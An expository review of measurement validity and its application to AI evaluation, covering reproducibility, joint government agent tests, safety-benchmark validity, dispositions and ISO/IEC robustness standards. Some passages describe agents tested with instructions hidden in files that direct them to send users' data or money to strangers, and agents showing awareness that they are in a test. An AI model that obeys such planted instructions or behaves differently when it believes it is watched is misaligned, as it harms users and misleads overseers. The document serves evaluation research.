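In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) objected that validity theory had become preoccupied with evidence and correlation, when validity is about what exists and what causes what. They proposed that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores.

Correlation may not be enough to make a test valid. A car's age correlates with its odometer reading, because older cars have usually gone further, but a car that spends a year in a garage gets a year older while the reading stays the same. The odometer measures distance because driving turns the wheels, which turn the counter. On this view, validity depends on that kind of causal link, so a thermometer was valid before anybody could prove it, and misusing a test doesn't make it less valid.

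Under the proposal, researchers should also shift their work toward explaining how the attribute produces the answers, which is sometimes possible. In one test of children's reasoning, a child sees weights on both sides of a balance beam and says which side will go down. The youngest children compare only the number of weights. Somewhat older children know that distance from the middle matters too, but can't combine it with weight, so they guess when the two conflict. The theory therefore predicts that these older children will do worse on some problems, because the simple rule happens to give the right answer there. The psychologist Robert Siegler found this pattern in the 1970s. The explanation that older children are just better at reasoning would not have predicted it.

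If Borsboom and his colleagues are right, a committee cannot make a robustness test valid by voting. No single attribute would cause the test's scores if robustness turned out to be four unrelated properties. Hyman suspected a similar problem with some psychiatric diagnoses.

A defender of the older tradition can reply that defining validity doesn't tell researchers how to establish it. They would still have to test predictions and compare methods to find out whether anxiety exists and affects the scores. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2026) combines the two positions for tests of AI. It uses existence and causation as the standard of validity, and several kinds of evidence to argue that a test meets it. Causation is also too weak a condition unless researchers specify which causes matter. Tiredness lowers exam results, for example, but that doesn't make a history exam a valid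 test of tiredness.

In *Validity and Truth*, Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh call a test valid if it is true that its scores measure the attribute, and show that whether this is true depends on the theory of measurement used. Classical test theory, which psychologists have used for about a century, defines a person's "true score" as the average they would get if they could take the same test endlessly without being affected by it. By that definition, the 70-kilo person on the faulty bathroom scale has a true score of 73. Latent variable theory treats scores as signs of an unobserved attribute that accounts for them, so the scale can be wrong about the person's weight.

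### Whether the attribute is a quantity

The Australian psychologist Joel Michell has argued since the 1990s that psychologists skip the even earlier question of whether an attribute is a quantity. Length is a quantity because lengths have an order and also add up. Anxiety or intelligence might have only an order, like the readings of a thermoscope. Michell thinks psychologists have mostly assumed that such attributes have more structure than that, rather than trying to discover whether they do. He partly blames Stevens, who in 1946 defined measurement as assigning numbers to things according to a rule, which almost any scoring system does.

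A test of the assumption has existed since 1964, when Duncan Luce and John Tukey published their theory of conjoint measurement. Suppose that how well people do on a problem depends on their ability plus the easiness of the problem. Call the abilities of three people a, b and c, and the easiness of three problems x, y and z. If the first person does at least as well on problem y as the second does on x, and the second does at least as well on z as the third does on y, then

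a + y ≥ b + x

b + z ≥ c + y

Adding these inequalities and cancelling b and y from both sides gives a + z ≥ c + x, so the first person must do at least as well on z as the third does on x. Checking this rule requires only judgments of "better" or "worse", but if the observations repeatedly break it, ability and easiness can't be quantities that combine by addition.

Borsboom and Mellenbergh pointed out in a 2004 reply to Michell that some statistical models of test answers assume a quantitative attribute and make predictions that data can contradict, so psychologists who fit such models are testing that assumption along with others. Michell's supporters can respond that fitting a model doesn't test the assumption separately from the others, and that a model may fit well enough even if the attribute's levels can only be ranked.

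A ranking is enough to set a pass mark, since the certifier only has to know which systems are above the line. It is not enough to say that a recogniser has become twice as robust, or to average its results across different disturbances. Those uses require robustness to be a quantity, and being able to count wrong words doesn't make it one.

### What the construct means

In *Is Construct Validation Valid?* (2016), the philosophers Anna Alexandrova and Daniel Haybron defend Cronbach and Meehl's logic but criticise how psychologists now apply it. They looked at research on well-being, where psychologists carefully examine the statistics of their questionnaires but pay little attention to what well-being is.

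Suppose people's answers to a life-satisfaction questionnaire are consistent and agree with their friends' ratings. A woman whose family controls everything she does may have learned to expect little, and may honestly report that she is satisfied. Whether the questionnaire measures her well-being accurately depends on whether well-being is satisfaction or also includes freedom. More correlations are unlikely to settle this, because people with either view could expect the same ones.

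Psychologists can reply that research can't wait for philosophers to settle a debate about well-being that has lasted more than two thousand years. Cronbach and Meehl also expected the meaning of a construct to become clearer as evidence came in. But a researcher who drops the questions about freedom because they correlate poorly with the rest has taken a side in that debate without arguing for it. Researchers could do the same by dropping questions about tactful omissions from a test of honesty.

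### A standard for the argument

Psychologists and educators have had a consensus standard for testing since the 1950s. The American Psychological Association (APA), the American Educational Research Association (AERA) and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) jointly write the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. According to NCME's *Testing Standards*, each association's governing body has approved it as best practice for its members.

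The 2014 edition of AERA, APA and NCME's *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* is still current, and is the newest English text on the associations' website. AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) named the people chosen to revise it, and NCME's *President's Message* (June 2026) said the revision was on track for public comment in early autumn.

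That edition of the *Standards* follows Messick and Kane and defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. A developer has to describe the construct, state how people should interpret the scores and for whom the test is suitable, and support each interpretation. The evidence may come from the content of the test, how people arrive at their answers, how the items relate to each other, correlations with other measures, and the consequences of testing. The *Standards* doesn't define intelligence or anxiety or prescribe a test for either.

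But the associations had to define validity itself, and Borsboom and his colleagues could say that the associations redefined it. Suppose a developer collects plenty of good but misleading evidence for an attribute that doesn't exist. By the associations' definition, the test has high validity until someone finds contrary evidence, but by Borsboom's it never had any. In practice the difference may be small, since nobody can act on facts they don't have. But the older question, whether the test really measures the attribute, gives people a reason to keep looking after the developer has satisfied the *Standards*.

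If an AI committee copied this approach, each manufacturer would state what it meant by "robust", which speakers and rooms the claim covered, and why it thought the score supported the claim. The committee would not have to find one robustness test for every system. The hospital could then check whether anyone had tried the recogniser on speakers wearing masks. But the hospital would need access to the evidence, and NCME noted during the 2014 revision that test users' need to evaluate complex software conflicts with companies' wish to keep their algorithms secret.

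It would also need someone able to judge the argument. An assessor can verify in an afternoon that a seven-point drop is below a ten-point threshold, but two competent assessors may disagree about whether the evidence for an extrapolation is good enough. And if each manufacturer chose its own meaning, two recognisers labelled "robust" might have little in common, even with sound evidence for both. Buyers could then no longer compare products by that word, and allowing such comparisons was one of ISO/IEC's reasons for writing a common vocabulary.

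## How well current AI tests agree and what they measure

Buyers can compare products by a common test only if different laboratories get nearly the same result for the same product. ISO 5725, an international standard on the accuracy of measurement methods, distinguishes two kinds of agreement. Repeatability is how closely results agree when the same people use the same method and equipment on identical items within a short time. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when different laboratories, with their own staff and equipment, use the same method on identical items.

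Standard deviations express both. If s_r is the spread of repeated results within a laboratory and s_L is the spread between laboratories, the reproducibility standard deviation s_R follows from

s_R² = s_r² + s_L²

Suppose several laboratories measure how much a television reduces the German speech recogniser's accuracy, and s_r is one point and s_L is three. Then s_R is √10, or about 3.2 points. Multiplying s_r and s_R by 2.8 gives the gaps that two results should exceed only one time in twenty, which are 2.8 points within a laboratory and 8.9 between laboratories. One laboratory could therefore report a drop of seven points and another a drop of twelve without either making a mistake, and with a threshold of ten, the recogniser would pass at the first and fail at the second.

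ISO 5725 also covers trueness, which is how close the average result comes to an accepted reference value. AI safety tests generally have no such value. Testers can still study how well results agree, and they often use human judgement in place of a reference value.

Few published AI results can be used to estimate even s_L. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 100,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2 per cent of the model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5 per cent in 51.9 per cent of cases. These differences are often impossible to explain, because 96.5 per cent of all the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test.

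### Joint tests by government institutes

Government AI institutes have been running tests together since 2024, partly to find out where such differences come from. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes a pilot led by the United States, Britain and Singapore that used a single model from Meta's open Llama family. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) covers the second exercise, which tested two open models for five kinds of harm, using over 6,000 prompts in ten languages.

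The third and largest exercise, reported in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), tested agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as email or a bank-transfer function. Singapore led the half on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used 156 tasks in English and translations into eight other languages. Some tasks asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained an instruction to send the user's data or money to a stranger. In the rest, the agent could do harm by accident, for example by posting a list of tweets that included a password.

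Two models acted as agents. Human annotators and two other models judged each run as a pass or a fail. According to the human annotators, the larger agent passed 33 to 57 per cent of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one passed 14 to 35 per cent.

Singapore ran these tests itself, once for each model and language, and most of the other institutes' work was translating the tasks and marking the results. The exercise was therefore not a reproducibility study in ISO 5725's sense, and with one run each it could not measure repeatability either. The number of tasks also limits what anyone can conclude from the scores. The standard error of a pass rate of 46 per cent on 156 tasks is

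√(0.46 × 0.54 / 156) ≈ 0.04

so the usual 95 per cent margin is about eight points either way. Canada's institute found that the larger agent passed 57.1 per cent of tasks in English and 47.4 per cent in Farsi. If the two sets of tasks were independent samples, the margin on that difference would be about eleven points, more than the difference itself. Comparing the languages task by task might narrow it. But the calculation also assumes that the 156 tasks are a random sample of some larger population, and the institutes had taken most of them from whatever public datasets were available.

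### Who marks the answers

Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the human annotators on 15 to 36 per cent of runs and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. Unlike kappa, these rates are not corrected for chance agreement. The annotators passed about 35 per cent of runs overall, so a judge that passed the same share at random would agree with them 54.5 per cent of the time (0.35² + 0.65²). On that rough assumption, 15 per cent disagreement gives a kappa of 0.67, while 41 per cent gives 0.10, which is hardly better than guessing.

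Some of the disagreements came from plain errors. One judge recorded an "outright refusal" even though it had noted that the agent started on a harmful task. Other disagreements were about what counts as safe. When an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, people usually failed it because it had started, while some judges passed it because it hadn't finished. In most languages the judges were more lenient than people, but in Mandarin they were stricter.

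The human marks were not a firm reference either. Annotators disagreed about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name, and some were quicker than others to call a run impossible to assess. The institutes resolved some of these differences by discussing cases until they had a shared rule. This makes the marks more consistent, but the rule, like the five-second hold in a Rockwell test, was agreed on rather than discovered.

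Research on agents often omits reliability figures. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers and found that 26 gave no chance-corrected measure of agreement between raters. Caban chose the papers to illustrate particular problems, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field.

### What a common protocol fixed

Britain led the cybersecurity half of the third exercise. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on two benchmarks in which an agent has to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into or decoding something. They agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per task, with the same tools, limit on how much text a model could process, and temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's output is). Each institute then changed one setting at a time.

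The ten attempts give some idea of how repeatable the results are. On the easier benchmark, one model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 45 of the 79 tasks, and the other did so on 39. The uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. Testers also have to choose how to combine attempts. A task that a model solves three times in ten counts as 0.3 if they report the average, and as 1 if they report whether any attempt succeeded. A company that relies on the agent would want the average, while a company worried about an attacker with plenty of time might want to know whether any attempt succeeded.

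Several settings mattered less than the institutes had expected. Doubling the text limit produced almost no extra successes, and rewording the instructions or removing one tool had no significant effect. The choice of benchmark mattered most. The stronger model succeeded in about two thirds of its attempts on one benchmark and about a tenth on the other, so a claim about its "cyber capability" would mean little without the benchmark's name.

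Temperature affected only one of the two models. The statistical analysis identifies it as the stronger model, although the report's list of key findings names the weaker one. A likely reason is that the protocol left two other sampling settings unchanged. These settings limited how unusual the weaker model's word choices could be at any temperature, but the stronger model had no such limit. The two models therefore ran under different conditions, although both were set to temperature 0.7.

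The test itself also had faults that the common protocol did not remove. One task told the agent to open a file called "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of such technical problems in 13 per cent of one model's failures and 40 per cent of the other's. In the fraud and leakage half, translators sometimes changed a name in the task but not in the tool, which broke the tool. Since a harmless task counted as failed if the agent couldn't complete it, a low "safety" score in some languages may partly reflect bad translation.

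So Seah and colleagues had standardized the tasks, the tools and the labels graders could choose from, but had not settled what counts as harm in borderline cases or made sure that every task was solvable.

### Guidance on running a benchmark

In early 2026, NIST published a draft guide, AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations of language models and agents. The guide is mainly for technical staff, and NIST acknowledges in it that such benchmarks cannot meet every aim of an evaluation. The institutes' network, by then renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, built on the draft in its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

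Under the network's guidance, evaluators should always mark every model with the same criteria and graders, but they may adapt the prompts to each model if they want to measure the most it can do. Otherwise, a prompt that suits one model but works poorly with another would make the second look weaker than it is. To avoid inflating the scores, evaluators should adjust prompts on one set of test items and report results only from a separate set, typically 20 to 30 per cent of the items.

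The network asks evaluators to repeat each item, calculate beforehand how many items they need, and report standard errors or confidence intervals. Repetition is necessary even at a temperature of zero, because the way a provider groups requests can still change a model's answers. Keller and colleagues list error bars among the basics that some benchmark reports leave out. A margin of error can describe how much the score varies by chance when the same items are run again, or how much it might differ on other items of the same kind. The second margin is usually wider.

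Both documents cover how to run and report a test. The network tells evaluators to define what they are measuring and justify their choice of benchmark, but it leaves the definition to them. Two evaluators could follow every recommendation and report their uncertainty well, yet measure different things under the name "safety". The network also warns that automatic marking pushes evaluators to measure a proxy that a machine can easily score. It asks them to check automatic marks against human ones, which would reveal inaccurate marking but not whether the proxy was badly chosen.

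### From a broad idea to a score

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, adapted a four-level framework from political science that shows where a definition can be missing. Its first level, the background concept, is everything people mean by a word. The systematised concept is one explicit formulation of it. The instrument is the procedure for producing results, such as a set of questions with instructions for graders, and the measurements are the results.

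Their example is demeaning text. A dictionary-like definition, such as text that threatens people's sense of dignity, is too broad to apply consistently. Researchers can systematise it as a list of patterns in language, such as comparing a social group to animals, objects or a disease. They can then train a classifier to find those patterns and use its yes-or-no labels as the measurements.

Wallach and colleagues argue that AI researchers tend to go straight from the background concept to the instrument, without writing down a systematised concept first. Two popular benchmarks for stereotyping, for instance, gave crowdworkers only a general definition, so the workers had to rely on their own, possibly conflicting, ideas of what a stereotype is. Writing down the systematised concept separates two disputes. The first is whether the list of patterns captures what is wrong with demeaning text,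 which people without technical training can argue about. The second is whether the classifier finds those patterns, which researchers can test with evidence, including the convergent and discriminant evidence that psychologists use.

A committee could set a standard at any level. ISO/IEC's phrase "under any circumstances" leaves robustness close to a background concept. Under the later draft, the systematised concept is the list of disturbances that each provider writes for its own product. A committee could instead standardise an instrument, such as a fixed set of recordings, without publishing the concept behind it. That would make products comparable, but nobody could show that the recordings had missed something, because the standard would not define what they were meant to measure.

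Systematising a concept can also narrow it too much. A new insult that fits none of the listed patterns would not count as demeaning. But because the list is public, a critic can point out the gap, which is harder when a classifier is the only record of the definition.

Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, add that evaluators should be equally explicit about the metric and the contexts they care about. "Demeaning text in a fifth of outputs" could refer to outputs users typically see or to outputs a hostile tester provokes. Their shared standard, like the psychologists', would set rules for the reasoning behind a test but not for its content.

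### What benchmark designers justify

Two large reviews have checked how often designers give such reasons. Bean and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts examine 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Branford and Kraft recount in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) that more than half of the benchmarks had a contested definition or none, and slightly less than half came with no argument or evidence for construct validity. Only 16 per cent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models.

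A contested definition is a less serious problem than a missing one. People may have good reasons to mean different things by "reasoning", and a designer who picks one meaning and states it has done what Wallach and colleagues ask. Failing to argue that a benchmark is valid is harder to excuse, though a benchmark published without such an argument may still turn out to be valid.

For *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) read the papers behind 210 safety benchmarks. They coded which risks each benchmark covered, how it turned behaviour into a number, and how it related that number to the real world. Only 79 benchmarks (38 per cent) explicitly tied their definitions or proxies to an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard.

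| What Yu and colleagues counted | Benchmarks (of 210) |
|---|---|
| Covered only risks that people already knew and had defined | 170 |
| Scored mainly or solely by the share of passes and failures | 166 |
| Tested single, isolated exchanges | 143 |
| Tied definitions or proxies to an outside framework | 79 |
| Stated which risks they left out | 72 |
| Distinguished degrees of harm | 36 |
| Justified those degrees | 14 |

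Yu and colleagues advise treating the exact counts as indicative, since people coded the papers by hand. The 38 per cent of benchmarks that use an outside framework also don't necessarily measure safety better than the rest. If a designer takes a list of forbidden topics from a company's usage policy, for example, the policy may leave out much of what people mean by safety, and a designer who invents a definition may do better. An outside framework is useful mainly because critics can compare the test with it, which they can't do for the other 131 benchmarks.

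A more practical weakness of pass-and-fail scores is that they don't account for how often people make each kind of request. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused similar shares of a benchmark's requests about self-harm (97.8 per cent) and its hateful or toxic requests (95.1 per cent). In a large collection of real conversations, about 5 requests in 10,000 concerned self-harm and 14 in 10,000 were hateful or toxic. Multiplying these frequencies by the share of each kind that the model answers suggests that it would answer a self-harm request roughly once in every 90,000 requests of all kinds, and a hateful or toxic one once in every 15,000. This sixfold difference assumes that real requests resemble the benchmark's, which would need checking. A rare answer about self-harm may also do far more damage than a rude joke, and most benchmarks don't measure severity.

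### Safety or general capability

A safety benchmark might also measure little more than how capable a model is. Ren and colleagues investigated this in *Safetywashing* (2024), which amounts to a large study of discriminant evidence. They took the scores of dozens of models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and used principal component analysis to find the single weighted combination that accounted for as much of the variation between models as possible. This gave each model a general capability score. They then ranked the models by that score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings matched:

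ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If two lists rank five models in the same order except that two neighbours are swapped, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9.

Scores on several well-known safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. These included ETHICS, which tests moral judgements about short scenarios, and TruthfulQA, which uses questions that many people answer wrongly. Scores on some other benchmarks did not correlate strongly with capability, such as MACHIAVELLI, which measures whether a model behaves ruthlessly in text adventure games, and a benchmark for social bias. More capable models scored as clearly less safe on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons.

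The results for calibration, which is whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, show how much the choice of metric can matter. The Brier score, the average squared gap between a model's confidence and the outcome, tracked capability almost perfectly, while a measure of calibration error alone did not. A model that is 90 per cent confident and right 90 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is 60 per cent confident and right 60 per cent of the time, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24, where lower is better. The first model scores better because it is right more often. A developer could therefore train a larger model and report its improved Brier score as progress on safety.

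A benchmark that correlates highly with capability may still measure safety. Models that understand more may make better moral judgements, just as older children know more words. But like Cronbach and Meehl's intelligence item that correlated too closely with age, a safety score that adds nothing to the capability score is of little use for choosing between two equally capable models.

The models in the 2024 study are now old, and its correlations may not hold for current ones. Later work has also found safety results entangled with capability, but in a different form. In the joint exercise, both agents seemed better at resisting malicious instructions hidden in Farsi than in English when the user's request was innocent. Canada's institute suspected that the agents were just worse at following instructions in Farsi, since they also failed to operate their tools more often in that language.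 It expected them to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable.

A test can reward an agent for doing nothing. Caban describes a study of ten agent benchmarks, in one of which an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the airline-booking tasks. The joint exercise guarded against this by counting refusal of an innocent task as a failure. That was sensible, but the pass rate then combined caution with usefulness, and France's institute found the overall figure extremely difficult to interpret.

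### A disposition instead of an average

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* that most AI evaluation goes wrong earlier, by treating performance on a set of items as the property itself. They consider both capabilities, such as being able to solve equations, and propensities, such as a tendency to leak data, to be dispositions, which are stable features that show in how behaviour depends on conditions. A wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if someone did.

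To measure a disposition, a tester first proposes which conditions make a difference, then measures those conditions independently of the behaviour, and finally varies them and records how the probability of the behaviour changes. An average over a fixed set of items skips all of this. Consider two agents that sometimes obey malicious instructions hidden in a document, with invented figures:

| How closely the hidden instruction resembles the user's request | First agent obeys | Second agent obeys |
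|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 20% | 0% |
| Loosely | 20% | 0% |
| Closely | 20% | 60% |

On a benchmark with equal numbers of each kind of instruction, both agents obey 20 per cent. If the designers make two thirds of the items closely resemble the request, the second agent's figure doubles to 40 per cent although the agent hasn't changed. The average therefore depends partly on the mix of items. The rows of the table don't, so someone who knows what kind of documents an agent will read can use them to estimate how often it will obey.

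The resemblance has to be judged independently, perhaps by people who rate the instructions without seeing what the agents did. If the tester called an instruction "close" because agents tended to obey it, the pattern would be guaranteed and would explain nothing. Voudouris and colleagues make a related complaint about item response theory, a statistical method that uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate item difficulty and test-taker ability together. The method may predict scores well, but it doesn't identify what makes an item hard.

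An average is still adequate for some purposes. A hospital can test a speech recogniser on a random sample of dictation from one ward's doctors and get a good estimate of the error rate there without knowing what causes the errors. The estimate stops being reliable when conditions on the ward change, for example when everyone starts wearing masks. A certificate has to cover many wards that the tester has never visited, so the tester would need to know how errors vary with masks, noise and distance from the microphone. Finding this out takes many more tests than estimating a single average, and the tests can still omit a condition that nobody thought of.

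For safety, one such condition is whether an agent can tell that it is in a test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to report signs of this, but its guidance doesn't cover tests of propensities. In the joint exercise's English runs, at least two of the larger agent's answers and five of the smaller one's showed some awareness that the task was a simulation. One agent invented an identity for a social security application and added a reminder to use such simulations responsibly. Testers could vary how realistic the tools look, have people rate the realism separately, and count the leaks at each level. If leaks became more common as the tools became more convincing, the average from a simulated office would understate how often the agent leaks information in a real one.

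## Robustness in the international standards

Testing how an AI system behaves under changing conditions requires deciding which conditions to vary and how far. For robustness, the international committee SC 42 explains how to make these decisions in ISO/IEC 24029, a series on neural networks. Part 1, a 2021 technical report, surveys the available methods. Part 2, a full standard since 2023, covers mathematical proofs. Part 3, which covers statistical tests, is a draft from December 2025. Voting on it closed on 28 April 2026, but ISO/IEC still lists it as under development.

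The series defines robustness very broadly, to cover "any circumstances". A separate quality model for AI systems (ISO/IEC, 2023) lists some of these circumstances: unseen, biased, invalid or deliberately misleading inputs, outside interference, and environmental conditions. A note in Part 1 of the series limits the discussion mainly to changes in input data, although the definition also covers hardware failure. A hospital's speech recogniser that stops working because a computer overheats is not robust by this definition, but the methods in the report are of little help in testing for that kind of failure.

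ISO/IEC also gives robustness to inputs unlike a network's training data as an example of a goal that is too vague to test. A network could meet this goal completely or not at all, depending on which unfamiliar inputs the tester picks. The improved version names the metrics and limits the inputs to the same domain, meaning the range that the developers intend the system to handle. A tester can test that goal, but it no longer covers inputs outside the domain.

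### What a proof of stability covers

Statistical tests can only sample a system's behaviour. Part 2 deals with formal methods, which can prove that a network has a certain property. Suppose a network f gives each image a label, such as "car" or "airplane". Its answer for an image x is locally stable within a distance ε if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the two images, often measured as the largest change in any single pixel value. A program that checks the property will prove it, find a counterexample (a nearby image with a different label), or stop without an answer.

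Many of these programs calculate the range of outputs the network can produce for the whole range of permitted images at once. Suppose a tiny network takes the brightness of two pixels, a and b, and outputs "car" whenever 2a − b is above zero. If a can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6 and b anything from 0.1 to 0.3, then 2a − b must lie between 0.5 and 1.1, so every such image gets the label "car". In a real network, the program calculates ranges like this layer by layer. If the ranges are too wide to settle the question, it splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again.

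Such a proof can cover far more cases than a tester could run. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a set of problems with small colour images in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each image is made up of 3,072 numbers, and every number may move up or down by one step on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. A single proof covers all the possible versions of an image, of which there are up to 3³⁰⁷², or about 10¹⁴⁶⁶.

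But the proof doesn't show that the label is right, since a network that labels every image a car is perfectly stable. Part 1 acknowledges that neither stability nor robustness guarantees the other, though it still treats stability as a strong indicator of robustness.

The proof also covers only one image and its close neighbours. The guarantee does not extend to other samples in the dataset (ISO/IEC 2023, Part 2). If a developer proves stability for 80 of 100 test images, each proof is certain, but the 80 per cent figure is a sample statistic, and how well it predicts stability for other images depends on how the developer chose the 100. Global properties, which hold for every possible input, are easier to state when each input has a clear meaning. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks in the competition, for example, take only five numbers, and a developer can list the valid values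 of each in a way that is not possible for pixels.

Many ordinary changes are also large by this measure of distance. Fog or a small camera movement can change thousands of pixels by much more than one step. Developers can state other properties, such as that a photograph of a car keeps its label when rotated by up to five degrees, but each property needs its own proof. ISO/IEC uses the term "proxy specifications" for the properties that developers check in place of real environmental changes.

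Stability is only desirable where the right answer stays the same. In German, "ein Bruch" means a fracture and "kein Bruch" means no fracture, and the two can sound much alike on a poor recording. A speech recogniser that gave the same output for both would be stable but dangerous. ISO/IEC therefore recommends stability checks for domains where people already know the answer should be similar throughout, so choosing ε requires knowing roughly where the right answer changes.

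A proof usually concerns an idealised network, because most verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their numbers. Ladner and colleagues report that the organisers tightened the competition's rules in 2026 because of this difference. Whether an input very near the boundary counts as a counterexample may still depend on exactly how the software runs the network.

Network size also limits verification. Part 2 describes self-attention layers as the most difficult part to verify in transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. The competition's vision transformers have about 70,000 parameters (adjustable numbers) and two or three layers, and they label only about 60 per cent of ordinary images correctly. Its largest network has 138 million parameters, but some of the problems for it allow only a single pixel to change. Large language models have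 billions of parameters, and their users care about changes that are hard to express as a distance, such as a rephrased question.

### What the statistical draft adds

In Part 3, ISO/IEC gives up certainty for broader scope and divides robustness into two kinds. In-domain robustness concerns rare or difficult conditions within the range the developers had in mind, such as an English technical term in the middle of a German sentence. Out-of-distribution robustness concerns inputs outside that range, or familiar inputs in unfamiliar proportions.

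ISO/IEC illustrates unfamiliar proportions with a speech recogniser designed for equal numbers of men and women but used where 80 per cent of the speakers are men. Suppose it gets 96 per cent of women's words right and 90 per cent of men's (invented figures). Its overall accuracy falls from 93 per cent to 91.2, although its accuracy for each group is unchanged. The drop matters to users, but it reflects who is speaking, not how well the software handles a disturbance.

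The draft also describes more specific properties that testers can examine by sampling:

- Stability means that the output stays the same under a specified disturbance. A tester might swap neighbouring letters in a text and see whether the system's answer changes.
- Sensitivity concerns how far the output moves. If a tester adds a cheerful sentence to a product review, the system's confidence that the review is positive should not fall by more than a set amount.
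- Reachability concerns a system that acts repeatedly, where each action changes the situation it faces next. The question is whether it can end up in a particular state, such as a collision between two aircraft.

A system can have one of these properties without having another. A speech recogniser might get 94 of 100 words right in both a quiet room and a noisy one, but miss different words in each. Its performance has not dropped, but its output is unstable. Reachability is the hardest to test by sampling, because a tester can easily miss the one sequence of actions that leads to disaster. ISO/IEC restricts the statistical version to systems with a small enough range of outputs, which seems to rule out an AI agent that can write any email.

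Under the draft's main rule, a system counts as robust "along that property" if its performance drops by less than the organisation's threshold. Two other methods have similar rules, one for the share of test cases that fail and one for the estimated probability of a failure.

The draft contains no thresholds for any of these methods. It also describes two methods that organisations should use only to show that one network is more robust than another, not that a network is robust. One estimates the smallest disturbance that would change a network's decision, and the other measures the curvature of the surface formed by the network's outputs.

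That restriction is sensible, but it is hard to see why it should apply to only two of the methods. A six-point drop doesn't show whether a system is robust enough either. It leads to a verdict only because the organisation has supplied a number to compare it with.

### One system and two thresholds

In an invented example, a program checks X-rays for fractures. It is correct on 94 per cent of X-rays taken in normal conditions, 88 per cent of those with added image noise, and 71 per cent of those from patients much older than the patients in its training data.

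| Condition | Accuracy | Drop | Verdict with a threshold of 8 | Verdict with a threshold of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 94% | | | |
| Image noise | 88% | 6 points | Robust | Robust |
| Older patients | 71% | 23 points | Not robust | Robust |

With a threshold of 8 points, the program passes the noise test but fails the test on older patients. Raising the threshold to 25 lets it pass both, without any change to the program or the X-rays.

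The draft requires an organisation that writes down 25 to justify the number. There might be a reasonable justification, for example if two doctors re-read every X-ray of an elderly patient. But the draft sets no limit on how large a drop can be justified.

The organisation should normally set the threshold when it first plans the system. If it doesn't, the draft allows it to set one during development, "considering a baseline performance evaluation". The organisation may therefore know roughly how the system performs when it sets the threshold, but it must set it before the formal assessment.

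It could also keep the threshold at 8 and narrow the domain. If the documentation limits the intended domain to patients under sixty and claims only in-domain robustness, the program passes every test that claim requires. This would be honest, and useful to a hospital that reads the documentation, but it would not help an older patient whose hospital hasn't read it.

Subtracting accuracies also hides the relative increase in errors. Noise lowers accuracy by only six points but doubles the error rate, from 6 per cent to 12. Among older patients the program is wrong 29 per cent of the time, nearly five times the normal rate. A committee that measured robustness by the ratio of error rates might judge the noise result much more harshly, and no experiment would show that either measure was the correct one.

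Chance also affects the result. If the testers use 500 separate X-rays in each condition, the usual 95 per cent margin on the six-point drop is about 3.5 points, so the true drop could plausibly be anything from 2.5 to 9.5, a range that includes the threshold of 8. With 5,000 X-rays in each condition, the range shrinks to between about 4.9 and 7.1, entirely below the threshold, so the pass is much more reliable. Part 1 describes using a statistical test to reach the decision, but the rule in the draft of Part 3 compares only the measured drop with the threshold.

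### Do the listed disturbances predict the others?

A narrow test could still support a broad claim if systems that cope well with the listed disturbances also cope well with others. Researchers have studied this mostly in image recognition, with mixed results.

The most encouraging figures come from *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), which covers 40 pretrained networks, each adapted in several ways to six image collections. The researchers trained the networks to resist one type of tiny, deliberately misleading change, then measured their accuracy on undisturbed images, on three types of misleading change, and on common disturbances such as snow and blur. With the most thorough form of training, the networks' rankings under these five conditions had an average correlation of 0.795. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the network that scores higher of any two under one condition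 also scores higher under another about 80 per cent of the time. For the smallest networks, the average correlation was 0.611, or about 72 per cent of the time.

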